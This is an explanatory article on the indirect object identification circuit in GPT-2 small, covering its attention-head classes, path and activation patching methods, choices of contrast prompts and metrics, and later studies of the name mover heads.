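# The Indirect Object Identification Circuit in GPT-2 Small

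## The task, the model and the proposed circuit

The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit is a set of 26 attention heads inside GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Attention heads are the parts of the model that carry information from one word of a text to another. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small favours "Mary" over "John" as the next word. In November 2022 five researchers proposed that these heads are mainly responsible for the model's choice between the two names.

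The proposed circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a paper in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a neural network runs by examining its internal parts. Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy and Buck Shlegeris worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and Jacob Steinhardt at both Redwood and UC Berkeley. Shortly before, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) had analysed toy language models with at most two layers. Wang and colleagues wanted an equally detailed account of something that a model trained on ordinary text does. To their knowledge, nobody had made a larger attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Neel Nanda counted the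 result as perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model.

### The sentence and the dataset

In "John gave a drink to Mary", Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. The task is to supply her name when the sentence stops just before it. Five positions in the sentence matter, and each has a short label.

| Label | Token in the example | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
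| IO | "Mary" | The indirect object's name, which is the right answer |
| S1 | the first "John" | The first mention of the subject |
| S1+1 | "went" | The token straight after S1 |
| S2 | the second "John" | The second mention of the subject |
| END | the last "to" | The final token, where the model predicts what comes next |

A token is the unit of text that the model reads, usually a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. The example has fourteen tokens, one for each word and one for the comma.

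Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every word on the lists is a single token, so the labelled positions line up across prompts built from the same template, and the researchers could average the model's internal values at each position. The templates are one or two sentences long. In most of them, the subject gives something or decides to give it. In two, the pair instead have a long argument, and then one of them "said to" the other.

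Each template comes in two name orders. The example is in ABBA order, where A is the indirect object and B is the subject, so the names run Mary, John, John, and then the answer, Mary. In BABA order, the sentence opens with "John and Mary" instead, and the token at S1+1 is "and". Because the dataset contains both orders, a model cannot succeed by always repeating the first name or always repeating the second.

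The researchers also needed contrasting prompts with the same grammar but no single correct answer. They created these "ABC prompts" by filling the templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". Either Mary or John could be the recipient, because neither name occurs twice.

To find out what a head contributes, the researchers replace its output with its average output over ABC prompts from the same template, then measure how far performance falls. They don't average over ordinary IOI prompts because every one of those contains a repeated name. That average would blur *which* name occurs twice, but it would still carry the information that one does, which helps with the task.

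Wang and colleagues say they chose this behaviour because it is linguistically meaningful and because a person can state a rule for it: of the two names, choose the one that is not the subject of the last clause. Redwood set out its criteria more fully in *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics*, an appeal for further tasks posted while the paper was still forthcoming. The behaviour should occur in the model's training text, a simple heuristic should describe it, and GPT-2 small should implement that heuristic. For IOI, the heuristic is to fill in the name that has appeared only once so far. IOI was an imperfect fit because its instances are harder to isolate in a training corpus than, for example, acronyms, which a search pattern can find. Criteria like these select for behaviours that are easier than most to explain, so success on IOI is weak evidence of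 how the same methods would fare on a behaviour picked at random.

### GPT-2 small and its attention heads

GPT-2 small is the smallest version of GPT-2. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card, it has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and OpenAI trained it to guess the next word in text from web pages linked on Reddit.

At each token position, the model maintains a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, called the residual stream. The vector starts as a representation of the token and its position in the text, and twelve layers then add to it in turn. Each layer contains 12 attention heads (144 in total), followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at END into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's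 logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each attention head or MLP reads from it and adds its output back, where later layers can read it. MLPs act on each position separately, so only attention heads can move information from the second "John" to another position. Heads can move information from earlier tokens to later ones, or from a token to itself, but not backward. Any information about Mary or John that the model uses for its prediction at END must therefore get there through attention heads.

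Two separate matters settle what a head does. One is where it reads from. The head computes a vector called a query at its own position and a vector called a key at every position it could read from, and the better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that position receives. The shares add up to one. The other is what it copies from there, which depends on two further matrices, the value and output matrices. In symbols, the output of a head at position *i* is

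Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · Wₒ Wᵥ xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that *j* receives from *i*, and Wᵥ and Wₒ are the value and output matrices. Queries and keys affect only the A term. An early head can thus redirect a later one, by writing something that changes its query, and leave untouched the rule by which the later head copies. The IOI circuit relies on exactly this.

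Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting both from zero, so the last layer is layer 11. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, which some papers write as L9H6.

### Measuring the behaviour

The standard metric for the task is the logit difference, which is the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the subject's name. A positive value means that the model gives the IO name a higher probability than the subject's name.

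TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example for a software library that exposes the internals of language models, gives the logits and probabilities for an almost identical sentence in which the gift is a bottle of milk. "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35, a difference of 2.74. Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so "Mary" is about 15 times (e^2.74) as likely as "John", with probabilities of 70.07% and 4.54%. The word "the" is slightly more likely than "John", at 4.67%.

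Subtracting one name's logit from the other's isolates the choice between them. The model also has to predict whether a name comes next at all, rather than an article or a pronoun, but anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out in the subtraction. A bias toward one particular name remains. According to the demo, a fixed term at the end of the model adds about 1 to the logit of "John" relative to "Mary", whatever the sentence. In one of the demo's sentences, the difference is 1.72 when Dan is the right answer and 5.28 when Sid is. Averaging over prompts in which each name takes each role corrects for such biases.

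The logit difference does not show whether either name is more likely than a word like "the", as Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Wang and colleagues therefore also reported the probability of the IO name. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. It scored the IO above the subject 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the IO name was only 49%, but very little of the remainder went to the wrong name. The circuit is meant to explain how the model ranks the two names, not why it expects a name in the first place.

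### The circuit

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads, MLPs and embeddings, and whose edges connect the output of one component to the input of another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To run the circuit by itself, they keep its heads as they are and replace the output of all the other heads with averages over ABC prompts. If the logit difference persists, the circuit is at least a candidate explanation.

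The word "circuit" has looser and stricter uses. In his glossary, Nanda calls it fairly fuzzy and poorly defined, but describes it roughly as a part of a model that performs some understandable computation. Earlier work on image models built circuits out of features, meaning directions in a model's activations that stand for a concept. The smallest unit here is an entire head, which is coarser. The claim that these heads are responsible for the behavior covers only prompts like those in the dataset, and the same heads may well do other things on other text.

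What the circuit computes, according to Wang and colleagues, is a procedure in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They assign the 26 heads to seven classes, listed here roughly in the order in which they act.

| Class | Number | Heads | Position | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
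| Previous-token heads | 2 | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | Copy information about the subject's name to the next token |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Detect the repeat by attending to S1 |
| Induction heads | 4 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Detect the repeat by attending to S1+1 |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
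| Name mover heads | 3 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Copy the name they attend to into the prediction |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | Take over when the name movers are knocked out |

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%. But it includes each head at only one token position, so it contains just 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

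In the example, duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads at the second "John" produce the same result by another route. Previous-token heads record at "went" that the preceding token was "John", and the induction heads match their own token to that record and attend to "went". The model makes its prediction at the final "to", where the S-inhibition heads read this information from the second "John" and write a signal that alters the queries of the name movers. The name movers would otherwise spread their attention over the names in the sentence, but this signal makes them attend mostly to "Mary". Since they copy whatever they attend to, they raise the logit of "Mary". The negative name movers partly reverse this increase.

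The circuit's detour through the second "John" makes sense because a repeated name is easier to detect there than at the last token. As the TransformerLens demo explains, a head at the last token that gives 0.3 of its attention to each of two copies of "John" produces much the same output as a head that gives 0.6 to a single copy, so counting names from there is hard. At the second "John", a head only has to find an earlier token identical to the current one. For this reason, the demo's author was fairly sure that a model with one attention layer could not do the task. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari has since trained a one-layer model with just two heads that performs a symbolic version of the task perfectly. That version is far simpler than English sentences, but the result suggests that the rule itself does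 not require anything like 26 heads. The circuit's size probably has more to do with GPT-2 small having to learn this behaviour alongside everything else in its training text.

The table omits MLPs because Wang and colleagues set out to explain only the attention heads, and left the MLPs running normally in their main experiments. In separate tests, knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model favoured the wrong name. Knocking out any one later MLP made little difference, but knocking out all the later ones together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. The later MLPs therefore matter jointly. The circuit explains how information about the names travels between positions, but leaves much of the processing along the way unexplained.

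Published counts of the circuit's heads differ. Wang and colleagues presented an earlier version of the paper at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022, and its abstract gives 28 heads and describes the task as one that "requires logical reasoning". The ICLR conference page for *Interpretability in the Wild* still has both the number and the phrase. The full paper gives 26 heads, lists each one in an appendix, and no longer mentions logical reasoning in its abstract. Its main text discusses only two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. The other three heads of these types, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, appear in an appendix, where the researchers call them "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are less clear-cut.

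## How path patching traces the flow of information

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not whether the model's answer depends on what it reads. To test that, Wang and colleagues altered the output of individual heads and measured the change in the logit difference. Such an experiment requires choosing what replaces the head's normal output and which later parts of the model receive the replacement. Both choices affect which heads look important.

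### Replacing a head's output

The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros. Zero ablation deletes everything the head writes, including information unrelated to the names. Zero is also an arbitrary value. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every prompt, later layers may depend on that vector, and zeroing it disrupts them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

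Mean ablation instead uses an average over reference prompts, which removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant. If a head always outputs some name, mean ablation removes the name's identity but keeps the fact that it is a name. The reference set therefore determines what the experiment removes. ABC prompts remove both the identity of the names and their repetition. The grammar survives because the researchers averaged over each template separately. The eighth token is "the" in one of their templates and "went" in another, so an average over both would mix an article with a verb.

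Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that an average of many outputs may be a vector that no actual prompt produces. Activation patching instead inserts the head's output from one other prompt, which removes only what differs between the two prompts. Researchers also call this resample ablation when the model is running on the original prompt and the inserted output comes from an altered one. Everything after the head responds to the change as it normally would, so the measured effect includes the effects along every route from the head to the answer.

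Path patching uses the same kind of replacement but sends it only to chosen receivers. The rest of the model still gets the head's original output.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit with path patching and tested it by mean-ablating whole heads. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that define an ablation, and no two of the seven earlier papers they compared had made all six the same way. A circuit's test score changes with these choices. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) compares circuit-finding methods that replace activations with mean values, values from a contrasting prompt, or specially optimised values, but it scores every circuit using values from a contrasting prompt.

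### The algorithm

A head can affect the logits both directly, through what it adds to the residual stream at END, and indirectly, by changing what a later head does. Activation patching measures the two effects together. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two arrangements that activation patching cannot distinguish. In one, head A affects the output only through head B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads from A and boosts or partly cancels its signal.

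Path patching separates these cases. The researcher picks an original prompt, a contrast prompt, one sending head and one or more receivers. For the IOI experiments, the contrast prompt is the matching ABC prompt. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head. To measure a direct effect on the logits, the researcher uses the final state of the residual stream as the receiver. The procedure then runs as follows:

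1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the contrast prompt. Freeze all the other heads at their outputs from the original prompt, so that none of them can respond. Recompute the MLPs and the layer norms, which rescale the residual stream before other components read it.
3. During this run, save the input that each receiver would have got.
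4. Run the original prompt once more with every head unfrozen, changing only the receivers, which get the saved inputs. Let everything after them respond normally.

The effect of the path is how much the logit difference in the last run changes from the model's usual value. Wang and colleagues averaged this effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Suppose that only two heads affect the logit difference. A head *h* writes in favour of the right name, and a later head *a* reads the output of *h* and writes one and a half times as much:

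logit difference = *h* + *a*, where *a* = 1.5*h*

On the original prompt *h* is 2, so *a* is 3 and the logit difference is 5. On the contrast prompt *h* is 0.

| What the researcher patches | *h* | *a* | Logit difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 5 | – |
| The whole head *h* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| The direct path from *h* to the logits | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The path from *h* through *a* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

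For the direct path, the receiver is the final residual stream. Step 2 sets *h* to 0 and freezes *a* at 3, so the saved value is 3, a drop of 2 from the original output. For the path through *a*, the receiver is the input to *a*. Step 3 saves an input of 0, and in the last run *a* computes 1.5 × 0 while *h* still contributes 2, so the output drops by 3. The two drops add up to 5, the drop from patching the whole head, because everything in this example is linear. In a real model, the drops for separate paths may not add up to the drop for the whole head.

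Freezing matters even more if the later head compensates for the earlier one. If a backup head *b* = 2 − *h* replaces *a*, the logit difference is 2 on the original prompt. It stays at 2 after the researcher patches all of *h*, because *b* rises from 0 to 2. Activation patching would therefore suggest that *h* has no effect. Path patching holds *b* at 0 and shows that the direct path contributes 2 to the logit difference.

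*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software framework for such experiments, repeated the search in GPT-2 small for heads that act directly on the logits. With the other heads frozen, patching the three name movers did more damage than patching any other heads. Yet mean-ablating all three without freezing anything raised the logit difference very slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. A head can therefore have a large direct effect on the answer without the answer depending on that head.

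The algorithm counts an effect as direct even if MLPs transform the sender's output on its way to the receiver, because step 2 recomputes the MLPs. This hides any processing the MLPs do, but not the movement of information between words. Bayat Makou and colleagues offer an option to freeze the MLPs as well, but they did not use it in their own search and acknowledge that MLPs may carry part of the effects they found.

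### Working backward from the logits

Wang and colleagues began at the output. They patched the path from each head at END to the final residual stream. Only a few heads in the last layers, the name movers and negative name movers, had a large effect.

The researchers then looked for what controls the name movers. An earlier head can influence a name mover through the name mover's queries, keys or values, and the researchers set aside two of these before running the experiment. The name movers seemed to copy whatever they attended to, so their values needed no further explanation. The keys at "Mary" were unlikely to hold much that was specific to the task, because "Mary" comes before "John" is repeated. The researchers therefore patched the path from each earlier head to the queries at END, and found the S-inhibition heads.

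The researchers patched paths into the queries, keys and values of the S-inhibition heads. The queries showed no significant direct effect and the values mattered most, so they traced the values back to duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John". Tracing the keys added the three "fuzzy" heads. They then patched paths into the keys of the induction heads at S1+1, which led to the previous-token heads. Paths into the induction heads' queries had no significant effect.

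The metric throughout was the logit difference at END. The search detects a head at the second "John" only if the head's effect still changes that difference after passing through the S-inhibition heads, the name movers and everything else that runs normally after the receiver.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the query step and reproduced the result for only two of the three name movers. Patching the S-inhibition heads' paths into the queries of 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference by 28.9% and 22.8%, respectively, of the gap between the original and contrast prompts. Patching the paths into the queries of 9.6 raised it by 4.9%. Patching the name movers' values made no measurable difference, which supports the decision to focus on queries.

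Path patching shows that one head influences another, and through which input, but not what the signal means. At each stage, Wang and colleagues therefore examined the attention patterns of the heads they had found and designed separate tests of what those heads do. To decode the S-inhibition heads' output, they returned to activation patching and replaced the output of all four heads at once, using specially constructed sentences. They chose this method so that later heads could respond to the change, because some name movers depend on the output of others and path patching leaves out such interactions.

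### From single paths to whole hypotheses

The original algorithm deals with one sender at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths from input to output. Their method rewrites the model so that each path has its own copy of the input. Take two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. The model computes

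*x* + *f*₀(*x*) + *f*₁(*x* + *f*₀(*x*))

The input *x* appears four times, once for each path. To patch only the path that runs through both layers, the researcher puts the contrast prompt in the last of the four places and the original prompt in the other three.

A hypothesis in this framework is a list of paths that matter. The researcher feeds the contrast prompt to all the other paths, and if the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the average size of any change the "average unexplained effect". The proportion that the hypothesis explains is one minus the ratio of this effect to the effect of replacing the whole input.

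They tried this on induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. In the standard account, a previous-token head feeds the keys of an induction head. This explained only 28.2% of what the model's two induction heads contributed, and adding paths over several rounds raised the figure to 73.5%. A search like the one for the IOI circuit could also find real parts of the mechanism but miss most of the effect, since it follows the largest effects and drops the small ones. Running the full test on a deep model is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, as Miller and colleagues note.

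### Choosing the contrast prompt

Patching can locate only the parts of a model that handle a difference between the two prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed this with sentences such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 small usually completes with another number. Adding random noise to a head's input lowered the probability of a numerical completion from 88.1% to 82.5% for head 5.6 and 83.9% for head 6.1. When they instead patched in the input from a sentence with a different number, the probability stayed at about 88%. The two heads probably help to recognise that a number is present. Both sentences contain one, so patching between them correctly excludes these heads from a search for heads that use the number's value.

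Heimersheim and Nanda list several contrasts for the IOI task that isolate different properties. The table shows these contrasts for the example sentence, whose names appear in the order Mary, John, John.

| Names in the contrast prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | Where the model represents the identity and position of the indirect object |
| John, Mary, Mary | Where it represents the identity of the indirect object, but not the position |
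| Mary, John, Anna | Parts that depend on a name being repeated |
| Alice, Bob, Carol | All the parts that deal with the names |

The choice of contrast prompt can determine whether a head is detected. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran activation patching on 500 IOI prompts. They inserted the output of one head at a time from the original prompt into a run on the contrast prompt, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they made the contrast prompt by changing S2 to the other name, they detected name mover 9.9 but missed 9.6 and 10.0. When they instead replaced S1 and the IO with random names, they detected all three but missed every S-inhibition head. They concluded that path patching and extensive manual inspection were both necessary to find the whole circuit.

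Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing key words with similar ones, so that the altered prompt is still a normal one for the task. They advise against adding random noise because it can break the mechanism under study. On ordinary prompts, the name movers gave the IO an average of 0.58 of their attention. With noise added to S2, they gave 0.26 to the IO and 0.21 to S1. Restoring the output of the S-inhibition heads then recovered much less of the logit difference than it did after a name swap (0.49 against 1.04).

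Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since shown that swapping the names can also make a search miss part of the circuit. With the swap, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26, but with ABC prompts, induction head 5.5 ranked second. These heads respond to repetition, and the swapped sentence still repeats a name. Zhang and Nanda did detect 5.5 with a swap, but they changed only S2 and patched in the opposite direction. Relying on a single contrast is therefore risky. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow contrasts to explore what each component tracks and broad ones to confirm a finished circuit. Wang and colleagues used ABC prompts, which are broad, for both purposes.

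### Choosing the metric

Probability is a poor measure for this kind of search because it cannot fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment with a changed S2, the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03 before they restored any heads, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most that much. Their threshold for detecting a head was a drop of 0.027, so they missed negative name mover 11.10, which lowered the probability by 0.022. With ABC prompts, the probability started at 0.0005, and they missed both negative name movers. They detected both heads in both cases when they used the logit difference.

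Probabilities also distort the size of an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most, but a patch that damages the model can raise it too. In a run on the contrast prompt, the model often gives the wrong name a much higher logit than the right one. Any damage will lower the wrong name's logit, which raises the logit difference without raising the right name's logit. They advise checking the two logits separately and comparing several metrics.

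Averaging can also hide a path's effect, because a path that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half has an average effect of zero on the logit difference. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer measures that cannot cancel, such as the average KL divergence, which compares the model's full set of output probabilities before and after patching.

### What patching can miss

The search for the IOI circuit used noising, which inserts values from a contrast prompt (here, an ABC prompt) into a run on the original prompt. Denoising inserts values from the original prompt into a run on the contrast prompt. The two methods can give opposite results. If the logit difference is the product of two heads' outputs, which are 2 and 1.5 on the original prompt and both 0 on the contrast prompt, noising either head removes the full difference of 3, while denoising either one alone restores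 none of it. If the logit difference is instead the larger of two outputs, both 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, noising one head changes nothing, and denoising one restores the full difference. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that noising fails to recover all the components when any one of them is enough, and that denoising fails when the model needs all of them together.

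Vaidyanathan and colleagues turned the discrepancy into something measurable. Write *Y*(*p*, *q*) for the logit difference when the model runs on prompt *p* but the head has its output from prompt *q*, with *o* for the original and *c* for the contrast. The effect of noising equals the effect of denoising plus an interaction term:

*Y*(*o*, *o*) − *Y*(*o*, *c*) = [*Y*(*c*, *o*) − *Y*(*c*, *c*)] + interaction

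The interaction is +3 in the example with the product and −3 in the one with the larger output. For name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small, denoising raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head, while noising lowered it by only 0.294, which ranked the head twelfth. In contrast, the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads had almost no effect when restored alone to an ABC prompt, where no name repeats, but all ranked in the top 26 under noising. The interaction tends to grow as the two prompts become less alike. Across all heads, the rank correlation between noising and denoising was 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with ABC prompts.

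Noising thus suits a chain of heads in which each step depends on the one before, but it tends to miss redundancy. Path patching avoids some of this problem by freezing the other heads, but only between the sender and the receiver. After the receiver the model runs normally, so backups can still mask an effect on the name movers' queries. Two senders that each supply enough of the same signal can also mask each other's effects when a researcher patches them one at a time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest reporting interactions rather than trying to eliminate them, as a warning that a head's apparent importance depends on the prompt or on other heads.

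Patched runs also mix values from two prompts in combinations that the model would not normally produce. Grant, Han and colleagues found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that three popular kinds of intervention pushed activations measurably outside their natural range. Path patching was not one of the three, so the finding applies only indirectly to the IOI work. Some departures are harmless, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) presents test cases with known answers for checking methods that detect the harmful ones.

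Using whole heads as units also limits path patching. Patching a head changes everything it sends along the path at once, even if the head has two functions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found an apparent case in their two-layer model, where one induction head also seemed to raise the probability of any word that had already appeared and was likely to recur. When many heads each perform a small part of one function, no single path has a large effect, so a search that keeps only the largest effects will miss these heads.

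## Name mover heads

Wang and colleagues call heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 name movers because, at END, they attend to a name earlier in the sentence and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. A head can meet this definition even if that name is the wrong answer.

Path patching had shown that these heads have the largest positive direct effects on the logit difference, but a head can have such an effect without copying a name. It could instead widen the gap between the names by attending to "John" and lowering that name's logit. The researchers therefore had to check where the heads attend and what they write.

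### Attention and output

Wang and colleagues found that the three name movers give an average of 0.59 of their attention to the IO across the whole dataset. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured each head separately on their own prompts and found that this share varied from 0.460 for head 10.0 to 0.742 for 9.6 and 0.812 for 9.9.

To measure what a head writes, Wang and colleagues used the unembedding vectors. The model has one such vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it computes a token's logit by taking the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream at END. Taking the dot product with a single head's output instead shows how far that head pushes toward the token:

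push toward name *N* = *h*(*X*) · *W*ᵤ[*N*]

Here *h*(*X*) is the head's output on prompt *X*, and *W*ᵤ[*N*] is the unembedding vector for *N*. For both the IO and the subject, they plotted this value against the head's attention to the name, summing its attention to S1 and S2 for the subject. A head's output is a sum over positions weighted by attention, so if the head copies names, the points should lie near a rising line. In a sample of 500, the correlation was above 0.81.

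This calculation leaves out the final layer norm, which rescales the entire residual stream before the model computes its logits. The amount of rescaling depends on everything in the stream, including the output of all the other heads. The push is therefore not in units of logits, and the correct conversion varies from prompt to prompt. Wang and colleagues tried to approximate the layer norm's effect, but the approximations were complicated and gave similar correlations and plots, so they kept the simpler version.

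A high correlation also doesn't show exactly what the head copies. Suppose a head attends to "Mary" and writes only that the name is a woman's. The more it attended to "Mary", the more it would raise that name's logit, but it would raise the logit of "Susan" just as much.

### The copy score

Wang and colleagues dealt with this possibility by testing the heads' weights on names in general. For each name, they did the following:

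1. Take the residual stream at the name's position just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's output-value matrix, *W*ₒ*W*ᵥ. The result is what the head would write if it gave all its attention to that position.
3. Convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, using the unembedding matrix and, this time, the final layer norm.
4. Check whether the original name is among the five highest-scoring tokens.

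The copy score is the proportion of samples that pass. Over 1,000 samples, all three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head in the model scored below 20%. Bayat Makou and colleagues got 96% to 100% when they repeated the test. These scores show that the heads copy the name's identity, since a head that wrote only "a woman's name" would seldom get the particular name into the top five of the vocabulary's 50,257 tokens.

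The test conditions are artificial, however. Heads in layers 9 and 10 never receive the residual stream as it stands after the first MLP, because eight or nine further layers have added to it by then. They also never give a name their full attention. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore caution that the measurements establish a tendency to copy, but not that a head copied the answer in the original run. The correlation partly compensates for this because it uses the heads' real outputs on real prompts. The case for copying is strong because the heads pass both tests, and each test covers a weakness in the other.

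A head's weights seem to predict its behaviour in context better in some models than in others. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used only the weights to score heads in several larger models on name copying. They then compared those scores with the heads' outputs on short prompts, such as "This is a document about" followed by a name. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.95 whether or not the head could attend to the surrounding words. In Pythia 12B, it was 0.86 when the head could attend only to the name itself, but 0.57 when it could attend to the whole prompt.

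A high copy score is also less distinctive than it seems from the gap between 95% and 20%. A score of 20% is far above chance, which is about 0.01% for five tokens out of 50,257. Elhelo and Geva's method identified the known name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small, along with 25 previously unreported heads that perform similar operations. Their usual criterion for name copying is stricter than the copy score in that the name must be the single highest-scoring token, but much looser in that this must hold for only 15% of the names tested. Some of the 25 heads may therefore copy only a minority of names.

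Elhelo and Geva suggest that the extra heads may serve similar tasks that nobody has studied yet. A head that can copy names belongs to the IOI circuit only if it also attends from END to a name, which the copy score does not measure.

### Name movers and induction heads

Induction heads also copy tokens, but they select them by a different rule. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that *followed* the earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. For example, after A B … A, it predicts B.

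The example sentence shows how name movers differ from induction heads. Its last token, "to", also occurs earlier, in "went to the store". An induction head at END would attend to "the", the token after the earlier "to", and raise the logit of "the". A name mover instead attends to "Mary", which follows "When" rather than "to". The IOI circuit also contains induction heads, but they act at the second "John", where they help detect the repetition.

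The division is less clean on other text. Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. The tokens have no grammar or meaning, so the only good way to predict the second half is to find the same place in the first half and copy what came next. For each head, the researchers took the dot product of its output with the unembedding vector of the next token. Most of the name movers, including the backup ones, raised that token's logit, and the negative name movers lowered it.

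Name movers therefore copy other tokens as well as names, even when predicting the next token requires induction. They might match the current token to its earlier occurrence themselves, as induction heads do, or heads in earlier layers might direct their attention to the right position, as in the IOI task. Measuring what the name movers write cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

Some researchers also use "induction" in a wider sense. A description of the visualisation tool HeadVis in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, treats "fuzzy" induction as the same operation carried out on features. The two contexts must match in some learned property but need not share a token. Under this definition, a head that attends to a name because of the kind of phrase around it could count as an induction head, so name movers are clearly distinct from induction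 heads only if induction means literal token matching.

### What else the heads do

Random tokens don't resemble ordinary text, so they reveal little about what name movers usually do. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by training a sparse autoencoder on each layer's attention output. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. For each head, they ranked the features by how much of each feature's direction came from that head, then looked at text on which the top ten were active.

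They described head 9.9 as "Copying, usually names, with some induction", which agrees with the IOI results and the random-token test. Their list of notable heads doesn't include 9.6 or 10.0. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, a post on autoencoders of the same kind, also reports a family of "name mover features", which predict a name that appeared earlier in the text.

The description of head 9.9 comes from only ten features, and Kissane and colleagues call their ranking an imperfect proxy. They estimate that about 90% of the model's heads do at least two unrelated things, and they warn that a head may appear to have one role only because that role is the most prominent. Their autoencoders also reproduced the outputs of the later layers poorly on IOI prompts. One explanation they offer is that these layers contain a separate feature for each name, such as "the name X is next", and that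 most of these features are too rare for an autoencoder to learn. Elhelo and Geva, using only the model's weights, found additional functions in every previously identified head they checked.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked inside a single name mover, 9.6. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of parts that each respond to one direction in the input and write along one direction in the output. They then learned which parts the model needs to reproduce its own predictions on the IOI task, and examined the most important ones in 9.6.

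One of these parts separates names from verbs. On a prompt about Jerry and Mary, in which Mary gives something away, its values were 2.87 for "Jerry" and 2.78 for "Mary", but −4.33 for "went" and −4.17 for "gave". Another responds strongly to names, and often more to a first mention than to a later one, with values of 5.22 and then 2.07 for "Kevin". A third responds almost exclusively to the first token of the text, whatever that token is, and Ahmad and colleagues found a similar part in head 10.0.

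Ahmad and colleagues conclude that head 9.6 performs several independent computations at once, which makes "name mover" too simple a label. They acknowledge that they have not established what each computation causes the model to do. Their results add detail to the original description more than they contradict it. Telling names from other words and giving weight to people who have just appeared both look like steps in finding a name to copy. Only the response to the first token seems unrelated to copying names.

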